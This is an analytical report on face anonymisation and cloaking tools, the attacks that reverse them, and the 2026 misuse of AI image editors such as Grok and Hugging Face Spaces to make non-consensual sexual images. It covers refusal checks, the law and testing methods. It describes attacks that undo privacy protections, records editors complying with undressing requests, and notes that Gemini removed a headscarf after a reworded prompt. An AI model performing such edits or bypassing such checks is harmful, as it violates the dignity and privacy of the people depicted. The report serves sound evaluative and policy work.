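FIVA had been among the best tools for hiding people from ordinary recognisers, but the trained network reversed most of its anonymisation. A tool that alters a real face can leave faint traces of the original in the new one. People can't see these traces and standard recognisers don't detect them, but a network trained on pairs of original and altered faces can learn to.

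HYDRO destroys the traces the same way regeneration destroys a watermark. It replaces the face, adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to clean up the result. The attack succeeded 97% of the time without the noise and clean-up, and 8% of the time with them. The attacking network had trained on HYDRO's finished pictures, so the low rate isn't due to unfamiliarity with them.

The clean-up may reintroduce some risk. At one weak noise setting, the attack succeeded 4% of the time on the noisy pictures, which were badly degraded, and 14% of the time after the clean-up. Removing noise can't by itself restore what the noise erased, but HYDRO's clean-up model also receives the reversed embedding of the real face, and the software blends the result with the original photo. Either step could leak information, or the attacking network may have learned more easily from clean pictures. The 8% figure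 comes from a slightly stronger noise setting than the one that gave HYDRO its best image-quality score. At that best-scoring setting, the attack succeeded 10% of the time.

Rosberg and colleagues also argue that nobody could undo the process exactly without knowing the random noise. That is true, but an attacker needs only a face similar enough to match. The experiment is better evidence, though it covers only one type of attacking network and one collection of video frames, and doesn't include NullFace.

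HYDRO changes only the face, so the person's hair, clothes and surroundings can still reveal who they are. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) preserves more, restoring the original skin tone and lighting after generating a new face. This makes the pictures more useful for research and fairer to people with different skin tones, but it also leaves more clues for someone trying to identify the person from a few candidates.

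### Replacements that a key can undo

Some tools let an authorised person recover the original face, for example when police need to identify someone in security footage. Yuan and colleagues separate a face's embedding from its other features, such as pose, and transform the embedding with a secret key. The same key reverses the transformation.

Labarbarie and colleagues use a diffusion process with no randomness, so a photo always leads to the same noise and that noise always leads back to the same photo. Their software uses the key to generate a list of plus and minus signs, then multiplies the noise by it. If the noise is (0.5, −1.2, 0.3) and the signs are (−, +, −), the result is (−0.5, −1.2, −0.3). Denoising this gives a different face. To recover the original photo, the software turns that face back into noise, multiplies it by the same signs and denoises the result. A wrong key produces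 another realistic face, so an intruder can't easily tell whether a guess was right.

At a false accept rate of 0.1%, ArcFace matched the anonymised faces to the originals 0.6% of the time and the faces recovered with the key 71% of the time. Recovery is exact in theory, but in practice the encoder loses some detail and the steps from photo to noise are only approximately reversible. When Labarbarie and colleagues ran iFADIT with the correct key, the recovered faces matched only 1% of the time, although Yuan and colleagues report that iFADIT recovers faces better than competing methods.

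A key with one wrong bit recovered the person only with G2Face, which hides the original face inside the new picture and doesn't need the right key to extract it. But guessing keys is a weak attack. The network that Rosberg and colleagues trained on pairs matched every FIT face without a key, though FIT also uses one.

The sign-flipping method may be vulnerable if it uses one key for many photos. Someone with a single original and its anonymised copy could convert both to noise, compare the signs and probably work out most of the list of flipped signs, which would unlock the other photos. A new key for each photo would prevent this, but someone would have to store all the keys safely.

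### Cloaks against face recognition

Fawkes and LowKey are free cloaking tools designed to counter companies that collect photos from the web to build face-search services. They alter a person's photos before she posts them, which moves the embeddings away from those of her unaltered photos. When someone later photographs her in the street and searches for her face, the new photo's embedding is not close to any the service has stored for her, and the search returns somebody else.

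Early cloaking tools did well in their developers' own tests. *Fawkes* (2020) reports 100% protection against recognition models from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but adds that a later workaround could expose photos people had already cloaked. *LowKey* (2021) reports strong results against commercial services but warns that a specially designed recogniser might get around the cloak.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that cloaking tools can't protect people from face recognition for long. As with cloaks against editing, the owner can't update a photo that a company has already saved. The cloak therefore has to work against every later recogniser, because the company needs only one that can identify the person.

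Researchers tested cloaking on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one person cloaked all their online photos and the recogniser tried to identify them in uncloaked ones. An older recogniser failed on 55% to 77% of these uncloaked photos, compared with 8% for people who had not used cloaking. The researchers then used the public cloaking tools to cloak photos of other people, and retrained the recogniser on both the cloaked and uncloaked versions. After that, people who had cloaked their photos were no harder to recognise than anyone else.

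A company could also wait for a recogniser that cloaking doesn't fool. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the recogniser it targeted. An update in April 2021 caused its new target to make errors on every picture and worked well against several other recognisers, but it failed against MagFace, published a month before the update. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces.

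Updating Fawkes didn't protect people who had used the old version. When half of someone's photos had the first cloak and half had the stronger one, the recogniser that the stronger cloak targeted had an error rate of only 6%. One uncloaked photo online also greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have several. The cloak can also draw attention to its user, since a detector identified cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

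A company might hesitate to adopt a more robust recogniser if it made more mistakes on ordinary people. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by running the most accurate recogniser first and using the robust one only when the first had low confidence, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary photos. Overall accuracy didn't fall.

These figures are old, and a test on a 2026 recogniser would be more useful to someone deciding whether to cloak a photo today. Still, cloaking has fairly clearly become less effective. In later experiments by Hanisch and colleagues, a retrained ArcFace identified more than 60% of people from photos cloaked with Fawkes, and Todt and colleagues rated Fawkes highly reversible. The argument also doesn't depend on any one recogniser. Its main assumption is that face recognition will keep improving, as it has so far.

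Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry most about people who would have kept their photos offline but post them because they trust the cloak. They conclude that protection has to come from laws restricting face recognition. That seems right for company-run search services, which a law can regulate, but such laws would do less against a stalker using free software at home.

### What it takes to undo each one

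The success rates in the table come from different photos and tests, so they show roughly how serious each attack is but can't rank the protections precisely.

| Protection | What an attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Other people's photos, blurred in a similar way | More than 60% of 1,000 people identified |
| Altered face, no noise step | Originals and altered versions from the same tool | 94% to 100% found for FIT, G2Face and FIVA |
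| Altered face, HYDRO | The same | 8% found |
| Sign-flipped face | The secret key | 71% matched |
| Fawkes or LowKey cloak | A newer recogniser, or one retrained on cloaked photos | Cloaked people as easy to recognise as others |

An attacker can get what they need to attack a blur or a cloak without contacting the victim, because anyone can blur a photo or run a public cloaking tool. Attacking an altered face takes more effort if its maker keeps the tool private, since the attacker must somehow obtain pairs of original and altered photos. The safety of a reversibly altered face depends on whoever holds the key.

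Blurred and cloaked photos still contain information about the real face, so a better model may recover it in five years from a copy saved today. If a tool has erased and replaced the face, a later model has nothing to restore. For someone who doesn't care how the picture looks, a solid box over the whole head is safer than any blur, but a narrow bar over the eyes is not enough.

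## Do editing services refuse harmful edits, and what has happened in practice?

The protections covered so far depend on the person in the photo or on the platform where a picture ends up, but the company that runs an editor can also refuse the request. Editors from the largest companies usually refuse plain requests for nudity. But in much of the abuse that researchers and journalists documented in 2026, the tool did not refuse, either because it had few checks or because the edit broke no rule about nudity. The people responsible therefore did not need the technical attacks described earlier.

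### Where a service can check a request

A hosted editor can check the written instruction, the source photo and the finished picture.

Checking the instruction takes little compute because it happens before the service generates anything. A text classifier can screen it, or the editor's own language model can be trained to decline certain requests. But the words alone often don't show whether an edit is harmful. For example, the handcuffs instruction that TarPro isn't designed to block would be fine for an actor's publicity photo.

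A check on the source photo can look for nudity, compare the photo with hash lists of known abuse images, or estimate whether the person is a child. It can also look for public figures, but perturbations like those of Zhang and colleagues might mislead that filter, and it doesn't protect people who aren't well known, such as a stallholder. MIRAGE cloaks a photo so that the source check wrongly rejects it, which can help protect the owner from unwanted edits.

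A check on the finished picture doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) propose such a check for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a note for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. They argue that nudity alone is a poor test because people also make sexual images consensually, so their check combines two measurements. A face recogniser such as ArcFace compares the face in the output with the face in the source photo, and a detector looks for sexual content. For example, if a service blocks pictures when both scores exceed 0.5, it would block a nude with a face similarity of 0.7 to the uploaded photo but allow a nude with an invented face that scores 0.1.

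Bouchaud and Faddoul call this a reasonable but not foolproof first filter. The similarity threshold is arbitrary, and an edit that changes the face just enough to fall below it will pass, even if the woman's friends would still recognise her. Nudity detectors miss sexualised pictures of clothed people. The check also fails when the user names a celebrity instead of uploading a photo. It can't establish consent, so it would also block a woman editing her own photo. The note gives no error rates.

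Researchers have got past these kinds of checks in published red-teaming, including a 2026 study of instructions placed inside images.

Anyone who downloads a model can remove the checks, because they are separate software. After that, the only protection left is what the developer built into the weights, for example by keeping explicit pictures out of the training data, and further training can undo that. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) treats downloadable models, and the repositories that share them, as the root cause of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

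### Grok on X

The largest documented episode involved hosted image editing in Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users got Grok to undress or sexualise people, including children, in uploaded photos by typing simple requests.

The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images made between 29 December and 9 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH used AI-assisted analysis to label 12,995 of them as sexualised, then scaled this up to about 3 million. A third count, by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh for Bloomberg,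 covered a single 24-hour period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's X may have become the leading platform for non-consensual deepfakes*. The hourly rates in the first two rows below are each total divided by its period.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised imagery of women | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised imagery of men, women or children | about 11,400 |
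| Oh | 24 hours | Suggestive or explicit images | about 6,700 |

The three rates are close enough to establish the order of magnitude. The gap between 41% and 65% can't be sampling error, because a random sample of 20,000 images estimates a share to within about one percentage point. It must come mostly from what each team counted as sexualised and how it labelled the images. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain, because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample and CCDH had to use software to help judge how old people looked.

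A more important limit is that all three counts cover sexualised images whether or not the people shown consented. Some of the pictures may show invented people or users who edited their own photos. The counts therefore can't be used to work out how many people Grok users harmed, though the number could be very large. In Oh's comparison, Grok's rate was still about 85 times that of specialised websites for this material, which averaged 79 new images an hour.

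When Reuters put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined. So rival products already had checks that would have stopped much of this, and xAI either lacked them or had set them loosely.

X restricted the feature on 14 January, though Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people. Reuters tested Grok twice and got fewer such images the second time, but couldn't tell whether the model, the policy or chance explained the drop. xAI didn't answer Reuters' questions. Outsiders can see that any hosted editor's behaviour has changed, but not what the company did or whether the change will last.

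### Free tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a site where developers had shared more than 2.9 million AI models by July 2026. It also runs Spaces, free demonstrations that let anyone use a model in a web browser. An image editor in a Space may be open-weight, but it runs on a company's computers, so someone can check what it does.

Hardly any editing services refuse harmful edits, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, an AI Forensics report by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026). They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none checked the instruction or the source photo. The audit would miss safeguards built into the models, since these don't appear in a Space's code.

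To address that gap, Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and ran a second test. They gave each model a single undisguised request to undress a woman in an AI-generated photo, and seven of the nine complied. The test was small, but it covered the editors that a visitor would find first. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

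To learn what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin then ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. The Spaces logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages. The researchers used an open-weight AI model to sort these into categories and checked a subset of its labels by hand.

The model classed 73% of the requests (about 790) as sexual. Of those, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the photo (about 60% of all requests), and 95% of the people targeted were women. Another 6.7% of the sexual requests (about 53) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable, so a filter for public figures would have caught few of them.

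The 73% figure is doubtful as a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. They stored no accounts or addresses, so a user who got an error and retried with new wording would count more than once. People whom ChatGPT or Gemini refuse also have more reason to look elsewhere than people with harmless requests. The figure is probably fairly accurate for free editors without checks, but not for image editing in general. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the photos showed real people.

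Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. Some people responded to the report by saying that the company can't moderate Spaces because they run whatever code a user uploads. In August, Bouchaud and Faddoul answered with a prototype that automatically tests whether Spaces can undress people in images, and found several that can. They report that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces use a framework that lets software query them directly. This answers the objection for most Spaces, but not for models that people download and run themselves.

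### Edits that expose nothing

In August 2026, 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* described a kind of fake that a nudity check isn't built to stop. Accounts on X were posting real photos of actresses with small changes, such as a more revealing dress on a red carpet or a more provocative pose. Others posted invented gym selfies. Viewers can usually tell that a pornographic deepfake of a film star is fake because they know she wouldn't have made it. The altered photos and selfies lack that clue, and the reporter, who covers AI fakes, doubted he would have spotted them while scrolling.

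The article is one journalist's observation and gives no count, although he describes many accounts that together have millions of views. X pays popular accounts a share of its advertising revenue, which gives their owners a motive to post such pictures. At least some of the pictures came from Grok and still carried its visible watermark, so X could have identified them as the output of its sister company's product without a forensic detector.

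Neither a safety classifier nor a hash list would catch such a picture. An editing tool would have to refuse because the edit alters a real person's body without her agreement, not because of nudity. According to 404 Media, fewer mainstream tools try to prevent such edits than try to prevent nudity.

Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the Guardian asked chatbots to alter AI-generated portraits. ChatGPT and Grok both removed a woman's headscarf but refused to remove a dress, although Grok offered a less explicit edit instead. Gemini at first refused to remove the headscarf but did so when the newspaper reworded the request. Claude can't edit images. The test followed a real case in which a French member of parliament posted a photo of a Muslim woman altered to show her without her headscarf and long-sleeved dress.

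The portraits were synthetic, so the results don't prove that the same services would alter a photo of a real woman, but other evidence suggests that many would. An article in the newspaper Dawn tested 25 paid image and headshot tools on photos of women wearing hijabs, and 22 of the tools replaced the hijab with invented hair. The other three gave inconsistent results. This looks more like a pattern learned from training images than a failure to refuse. Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab* reports that a Muslim writer is suing X over pictures in which users removed her hijab with Grok.

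A stricter rule would also block some legitimate edits. Removing a hat, changing a hairstyle and trying on clothes are ordinary uses of an image editor, and the service can't tell whether the person in the photo is the one asking. It could ask users to confirm that they have permission, which would deter some people but not determined ones. It could also treat religious dress as it treats nudity, though it would then refuse some women who want to edit their own portraits. That drawback seems small, since a refused user only goes without a picture, while the edit can humiliate someone who never agreed to it.

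### Removing a picture within 48 hours

Laws on these images either require platforms to remove them or restrict the tools that make them. The US Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's hash-based service of the same name, makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them after a valid request from the person depicted. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) gives the removal deadline as 48 hours in both the United States and the United Kingdom. EU law sets no fixed deadline.

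A removal duty begins only when the victim finds the picture. At the rate Oh measured, Grok would have produced about 320,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours a platform has to act on one request. The duty also covers only some harmful edits. Reuters, which hadn't asked Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, noted that the Act could apply to those. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini may fall outside it, and one that removes her headscarf almost certainly does.

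Shultz and colleagues raise similar complaints about Europe, where the strongest duties apply to the largest platforms while most of the material is on small sites, many of them offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, of whom 46 were women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images live on the sites. Another 22 had pages that placed links to AI generation tools beside their portraits or biographies, and some of the remaining entries were old search results that led to no content. The pages with links matter for policy because there is no image to remove until a visitor follows the link and makes one.

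### Banning the tools

Minnesota's law targets nudification tools themselves. The objection to it is that the First Amendment protects making images, with limited exceptions, and that a ban on software takes effect before anyone has made an unlawful picture. This objection is weak when the law is applied to a site whose only purpose is to undress people in photos, but stronger when it is applied to a general editor, because a company afraid of penalties might block lawful nudes, medical pictures or satire.

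The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to that particular edit. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Someone who puts a system on the market breaks the rule in either of two situations. One is that making such material is the system's intended purpose. The other has two parts, both of which must hold:

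- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report.

A general editor is therefore lawful if its checks are good enough, and an occasional failure doesn't by itself make it illegal. An editor that undresses a woman in response to one plain request, as seven did in the AI Forensics test, looks hard to defend under the second rule. It is less clear who would be liable. The ban applies to those who place a system on the market, put it into service or use it, and doesn't mention sites that host other people's tools. If a developer releases a harmless open-weight editor and a stranger later fine-tunes it, the developer's liability will depend on whether fine-tuning counts as "significant technical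 modification". Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models and to place duties on hosts, app stores and payment providers.

The AI Act's ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system for the purpose of making such material, and the Act's definition of that word excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A former partner who makes a fake at home is probably not covered. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize producing manipulated sexual material of this kind and then making it available to the public.

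Under the new text, an edit also doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act. The ban therefore mostly doesn't cover the altered red-carpet photos or the removed headscarves. It is less clear whether it covers edits that put someone in underwear or a bikini, which X promised in January to block, because that depends on what counts as an intimate part. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

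Fines for breaking the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and that individuals can file complaints or go to court. On the first day the ban applied, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep such apps from spreading.

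That afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, and the politicians who commissioned the research want tougher enforcement. But the only site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. Operators outside the EU can ignore fines more easily, so the ban's effect may depend mainly on whether app stores and search engines stop directing people to their sites.

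## How should robustness be measured, and is imperfect protection worth having?

Laws and refusals leave gaps, so many people will keep protecting their own pictures and need to know how well the protections work. Published tests contradict one another. PhotoGuard cut FLUX.2's editing success rate from 83% to 6% in tests by Grebe and colleagues. When Abdel Magid and colleagues tested full-body photos, FLUX.1 Kontext succeeded 82% of the time with or without PhotoGuard. In a later test, PhotoGuard scored worse than no protection. Some of this variation comes from real differences between editors, but much of it comes from how researchers set up the tests and what they counted as success.

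### What a fair test includes

Developers usually test a protection against attacks that already exist. Adaptive evaluation assumes an opponent who knows how the protection works and designs the attack accordingly. Hönig and colleagues argue that cloaks need this kind of test because teams have repeatedly reported strong defences for image classifiers, sometimes after trying adaptive attacks of their own, only for another team to break them with a better attack. Mist's developers tested their cloak against the purifier DiffPure, but they used an outdated, low-resolution model, and DiffPure worked much better with a newer one. Glaze's developers reported that it withstood an upscaling attack, but Hönig and colleagues defeated it by changing one step of that attack.

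A test can also be unfair to the protection. An attacker who has unlimited queries or may ruin the image will defeat almost any protection, which is why Madden and colleagues limited both queries and image damage in their hash study. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues gave their attacker only public models and ordinary photos, with no cloaked examples, so its success is hard to dismiss. Pleimling and colleagues propose as a minimum standard that any new protection should survive an ordinary image-to-image model.

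The choice of editor matters as much as the choice of attacker. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues report separate results for attackers who use the editor the owner planned for, use a different one, or clean the photo before editing it. Testing only the planned editor gives a best-case result. Tests should also include editors that people use now, since a cloak's designers have had years to study the old ones.

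A robustness test has to limit how much both the cloak and the attacker can damage the photo, because ruining the photo will stop any edit and remove any cloak. At ε = 16/255, which Zhao, Zhai and colleagues consider the highest strength anyone would realistically use, the six cloaks they tested changed the photos by an LPIPS of 0.26 to 0.46 before any editing.

The test also needs a control group of unprotected photos, because editors often fail on those too. FLUX.1 Kontext failed on about 18% of clean photos, so if 20% of its edits fail on cloaked photos, the cloak has done almost nothing.

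### Checking that the harm survived

Developers of cloaks have often measured success by comparing the edited cloaked photo with the edited clean one, pixel by pixel. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures track the harm people fear most, being undressed by software. They used 648 AI-generated pictures of clothed adults, four cloaks, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model on which the developers had built and tested the cloaks. They checked whether each result was sexual, whether it looked natural and whether the face still matched.

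Two standard pixel measures, PSNR and SSIM, barely correlated with whether the result was sexual (−0.16 and −0.18). An editing model can produce two quite different pictures from the same photo, and both can be equally harmful. For example, changing the wall colour behind the woman would lower the pixel score without protecting her.

The study's own defence score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no sexual content. Unprotected photos scored 0.489 because the edit sometimes failed anyway. PhotoGuard scored 0.328, which is worse than no protection. AdvPaint scored 0.951, but only when the attacker repainted exactly the area that the owner's software had assumed, and no owner can know that area in advance.

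Qiwei and colleagues conclude that any mismatch in the area makes the protections collapse. This is right for large mismatches, where AdvPaint's score fell to 0.283, but their own control suggests a milder conclusion for small ones. A small mismatch lowered AdvPaint's score to 0.739 and that of unprotected photos to 0.146, so AdvPaint's lead over no protection grew from 0.46 to 0.59.

The defence score also doesn't measure whether the face is still recognisable. With PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, face similarity in the edited images fell from 0.60 to about 0.10. If the woman's friends could no longer recognise her, these cloaks reduced the harm even where the picture was still sexual. Qiwei and colleagues consider that insufficient, and a recogniser's low score is weak evidence of what friends would see. Abdel Magid and colleagues' results for FIBO-Edit are similarly hard to interpret.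 PhotoGuard cut face similarity from 0.84 to 0.46, but an AI judge meant to reject edits that changed the person passed about 81% of them with or without the cloak. Neither team asked people to compare the faces, which would help show whether the person was still recognisable.

### PREEMPT and chains of edits

People who alter a picture often make several changes, but most tests stop after one. Tang and Bharati (2026), in *PREEMPT*, followed protections through chains of four edits. They tested four cloaks (PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and SDST) at ε = 12/255 and four watermarks (Robust-Wide, TrustMark, VINE and WAM) on faces, artworks and objects. Their main measure is a survival ratio:

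S(d) / S(0)

Here d is the number of edits. For a watermark, S is the share of the hidden message that the detector reads correctly, so a watermark whose S falls from 100% to 90% after two edits has a ratio of 0.9. For a cloak, S is the similarity between the edited picture and the original, measured by a model suited to the subject, such as a face recogniser.

An unprotected photo also becomes less like the original when someone edits it. Tang and Bharati therefore put unprotected photos through the same edits and calculated the gap:

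Δ(d) = S_clean(d) − S_protected(d)

After one edit with InstructPix2Pix, similarity was 0.729 for unprotected photos and 0.270 for photos protected with AdvDM, a gap of 0.459. The table also includes the other cloaks, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Cloak | Similarity before editing | After one edit | Gap to unprotected | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.729 | – | 0.73 |
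| AdvDM | 0.872 | 0.270 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.900 | 0.453 | 0.276 | 0.50 |
| SDST | 0.909 | 0.459 | 0.270 | 0.50 |
| Mist | 0.901 | 0.469 | 0.260 | 0.52 |

The gap and the ratio rank the cloaks in opposite orders. A cloak works when the edited picture stops resembling its subject, but the ratio counts every fall in similarity as lost protection, so an unprotected photo scores best. Tang and Bharati describe Mist as one of the strongest methods after a single edit, although it has the smallest gap. The gap is the reliable measure for cloaks, and Tang and Bharati's claims about how fast cloaks degrade or change rank also need to be reassessed using it.

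The gap also doesn't show whether the edit succeeded, because a fall of 0.459 could mean either a ruined picture or a convincing picture of somebody else.

After four edits of the same kind, the similarity of unprotected photos had fallen to about 0.49, and every cloak pushed it lower. The first edit accounted for 63% to 93% of the change, depending on the cloak. If the first edits in these chains behaved like the single edits in the table, AdvDM's gap shrank to roughly 0.26 after four edits while PhotoGuard's stayed near 0.28, erasing AdvDM's large lead after one edit. This supports the main point of *PREEMPT*, that a one-edit test poorly predicts results after further edits.

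The ratio suits watermarks better. After one edit, the detectors still read 97% of the bits for Robust-Wide, 90% for VINE, 87% for TrustMark and 82% for WAM. But a destroyed watermark matches about half its bits by chance, so a ratio of 0.5 means the watermark is gone. WAM's 82% is about 26 of 32 bits, which would still count as marked under the 23-of-32 rule that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used.

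Both editors in *PREEMPT*, InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 2.1, are several generations old, and neither reads the source photo as reference tokens the way FLUX.2 does. Tang and Bharati designed the method so that others can swap in newer editors, but until someone does, the results apply to tools that few people would now choose. They also treat deliberate purification as a separate question, so their main results are little guide to how the method would hold up against a determined attacker.

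### Does routine processing remove a cloak?

Tang and Bharati conclude that routine processing, such as compression or a change of brightness, generally does not defeat existing protections. However, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, conclude that protections struggle to withstand it. Both teams tested PhotoGuard and Mist.

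Tang and Bharati processed a cloaked photo and compared it with the original, with no AI edit in between. PhotoGuard's similarity was 0.900 before processing and averaged 0.883 after it, which means the processed photo still carried some alteration, but not that an editor would still fail on it. Sun, Lan and colleagues tested what the photo's owner cares about, which is how the cloak affects a generative model's output. They compressed and shrank 100 cloaked celebrity portraits, as a platform might, gave them to generative models, and compared the results with those from clean portraits. With a model that turns a portrait into a talking video, processing reduced the difference, measured by FID, from 273 to 127 for PhotoGuard and from 278 to 126 for Mist.

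The portrait study's conclusion is still a little too sweeping. DF-RAP, a cloak designed to withstand compression by social networks, did lose most of its effect on edits, which fell from an LPIPS of 0.46 to 0.31 after compression alone and to 0.16 after compression and shrinking. But FaceLock, a cloak aimed at InstructPix2Pix, fell only from 0.38 to 0.35. A third cloak, FaceShield, had little effect to lose, with an LPIPS of 0.10 beforehand.

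Sun, Lan and colleagues also did not process clean portraits in the same way before editing them, as a control. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues did this with a different editor and found that compression alone changed the edits of uncloaked photos by 0.18. DF-RAP's remaining 0.16 may therefore come entirely from the processing, which would mean the cloak no longer had any effect.

*PREEMPT* provides some evidence on the owner's question because its editing chains mix routine processing with AI edits. After these chains, cloaked photos resembled the originals less than unprotected photos did. Together with FaceLock's result, this suggests that a fairly strong cloak can survive some processing when the attacker uses an old editor that the cloak was built for. On FLUX.2, VETO survived such processing only in its hardened, more visible version.

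Routine processing can make some watermarks unreadable. In *PREEMPT*, after changes to a picture's framing or orientation, the detectors for Robust-Wide and VINE read 45% to 54% of the bits correctly, which is no better than guessing. The detectors for TrustMark and WAM stayed close to 100%.

### What repeated tries do

An attacker who gets a bad result can run the editor again. If a protection blocks 88% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it blocks five in a row with probability 0.88⁵ = 0.53, so at least one gets through 47% of the time. Over ten attempts, that rises to 72%. A protection that does well in a one-try test can therefore fail against an attacker who spends a few minutes retrying.

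Attempts are rarely independent, however, because some pictures are much easier to protect than others. Hönig and colleagues found large differences between artists. If the protection always holds for half the photos and blocks 76% of attempts on the rest, the average is still 88%. But at least one of five tries succeeds on only 37% of photos, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. Grebe and colleagues found that at least one of five tries against VETO succeeded about half as often as independence predicts.

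An attacker can vary the attempts by changing the editor or the cleaning method, as Hönig and colleagues did in their best-of-four comparison. A hosted service can count refusals and block the account. The most useful figure for a photo's owner would be the share of photos that stay protected through all of, say, ten varied attempts, but researchers seldom report it.

The table sets out how some of the tests in this report compare on these points.

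| Test | Editors or generators | Unprotected control | Attempts to remove the protection | Repeated tries | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VetoBench | FLUX.2, FIBO-Edit | Yes | Routine processing, a general purifier | Five | AI model and people |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | FLUX.1 Kontext, FIBO-Edit | Yes | None | None reported | AI model |
| Qiwei and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | None | None reported | Detection software |
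| Tang and Bharati | InstructPix2Pix, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Yes, for cloaks | Two general purifiers, reported separately | None reported | Similarity software |
| Sun, Lan and colleagues | Four older models | Clean photos, but not processed | Routine processing, a general purifier | None reported | Similarity software |
| Hönig and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Yes | Four treatments | Best of four | People |

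VetoBench covers the most ground, but nobody in that test designed an attack specifically against VETO.

### The argument about false security

Hönig and colleagues think that tools like Glaze can leave artists worse off, partly because an artist gets only one chance to protect a picture while attacks keep improving. An artist who trusts the tool may also publish work she would otherwise have kept back, and the cloak always slightly spoils the art she shows. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had earlier made much the same argument about face recognition, and TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) also criticizes Glaze and Nightshade for giving false protection.

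In a published reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team accepted part of this. Its own tests confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. But the team objected that the attack removes the cloak by discarding the artist's pixels and filling the gaps with pixels the model predicts, so removing more of the cloak also removes more of the style. By this account, art with flat colours and little texture is the most vulnerable, while the attack visibly degrades textured work, faces and high-contrast pictures.

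The objection is sound in principle, because regeneration causes the same loss of fine detail elsewhere, but the evidence for it is limited. The team showed sample images rather than counts, and its first samples came from its own version of the attack. It later added results from the researchers' code, which it acknowledged produced better pictures. In the votes that Hönig and colleagues collected, however, imitations made from cleaned art came fairly close to those made from unprotected art.

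The Glaze team had already raised the question of fair testing in December 2023, after an earlier purifier, IMPRESS, had apparently defeated Glaze. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found several faults in the IMPRESS evaluation. It concentrated on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whom the base model could already imitate, so a good result after purification doesn't show that the purifier recovered anything. It also measured success by asking the model CLIP to name the genre, but CLIP can still classify a badly damaged cubist painting as cubist. Shan and colleagues also found that the purifier blurred even clean art.

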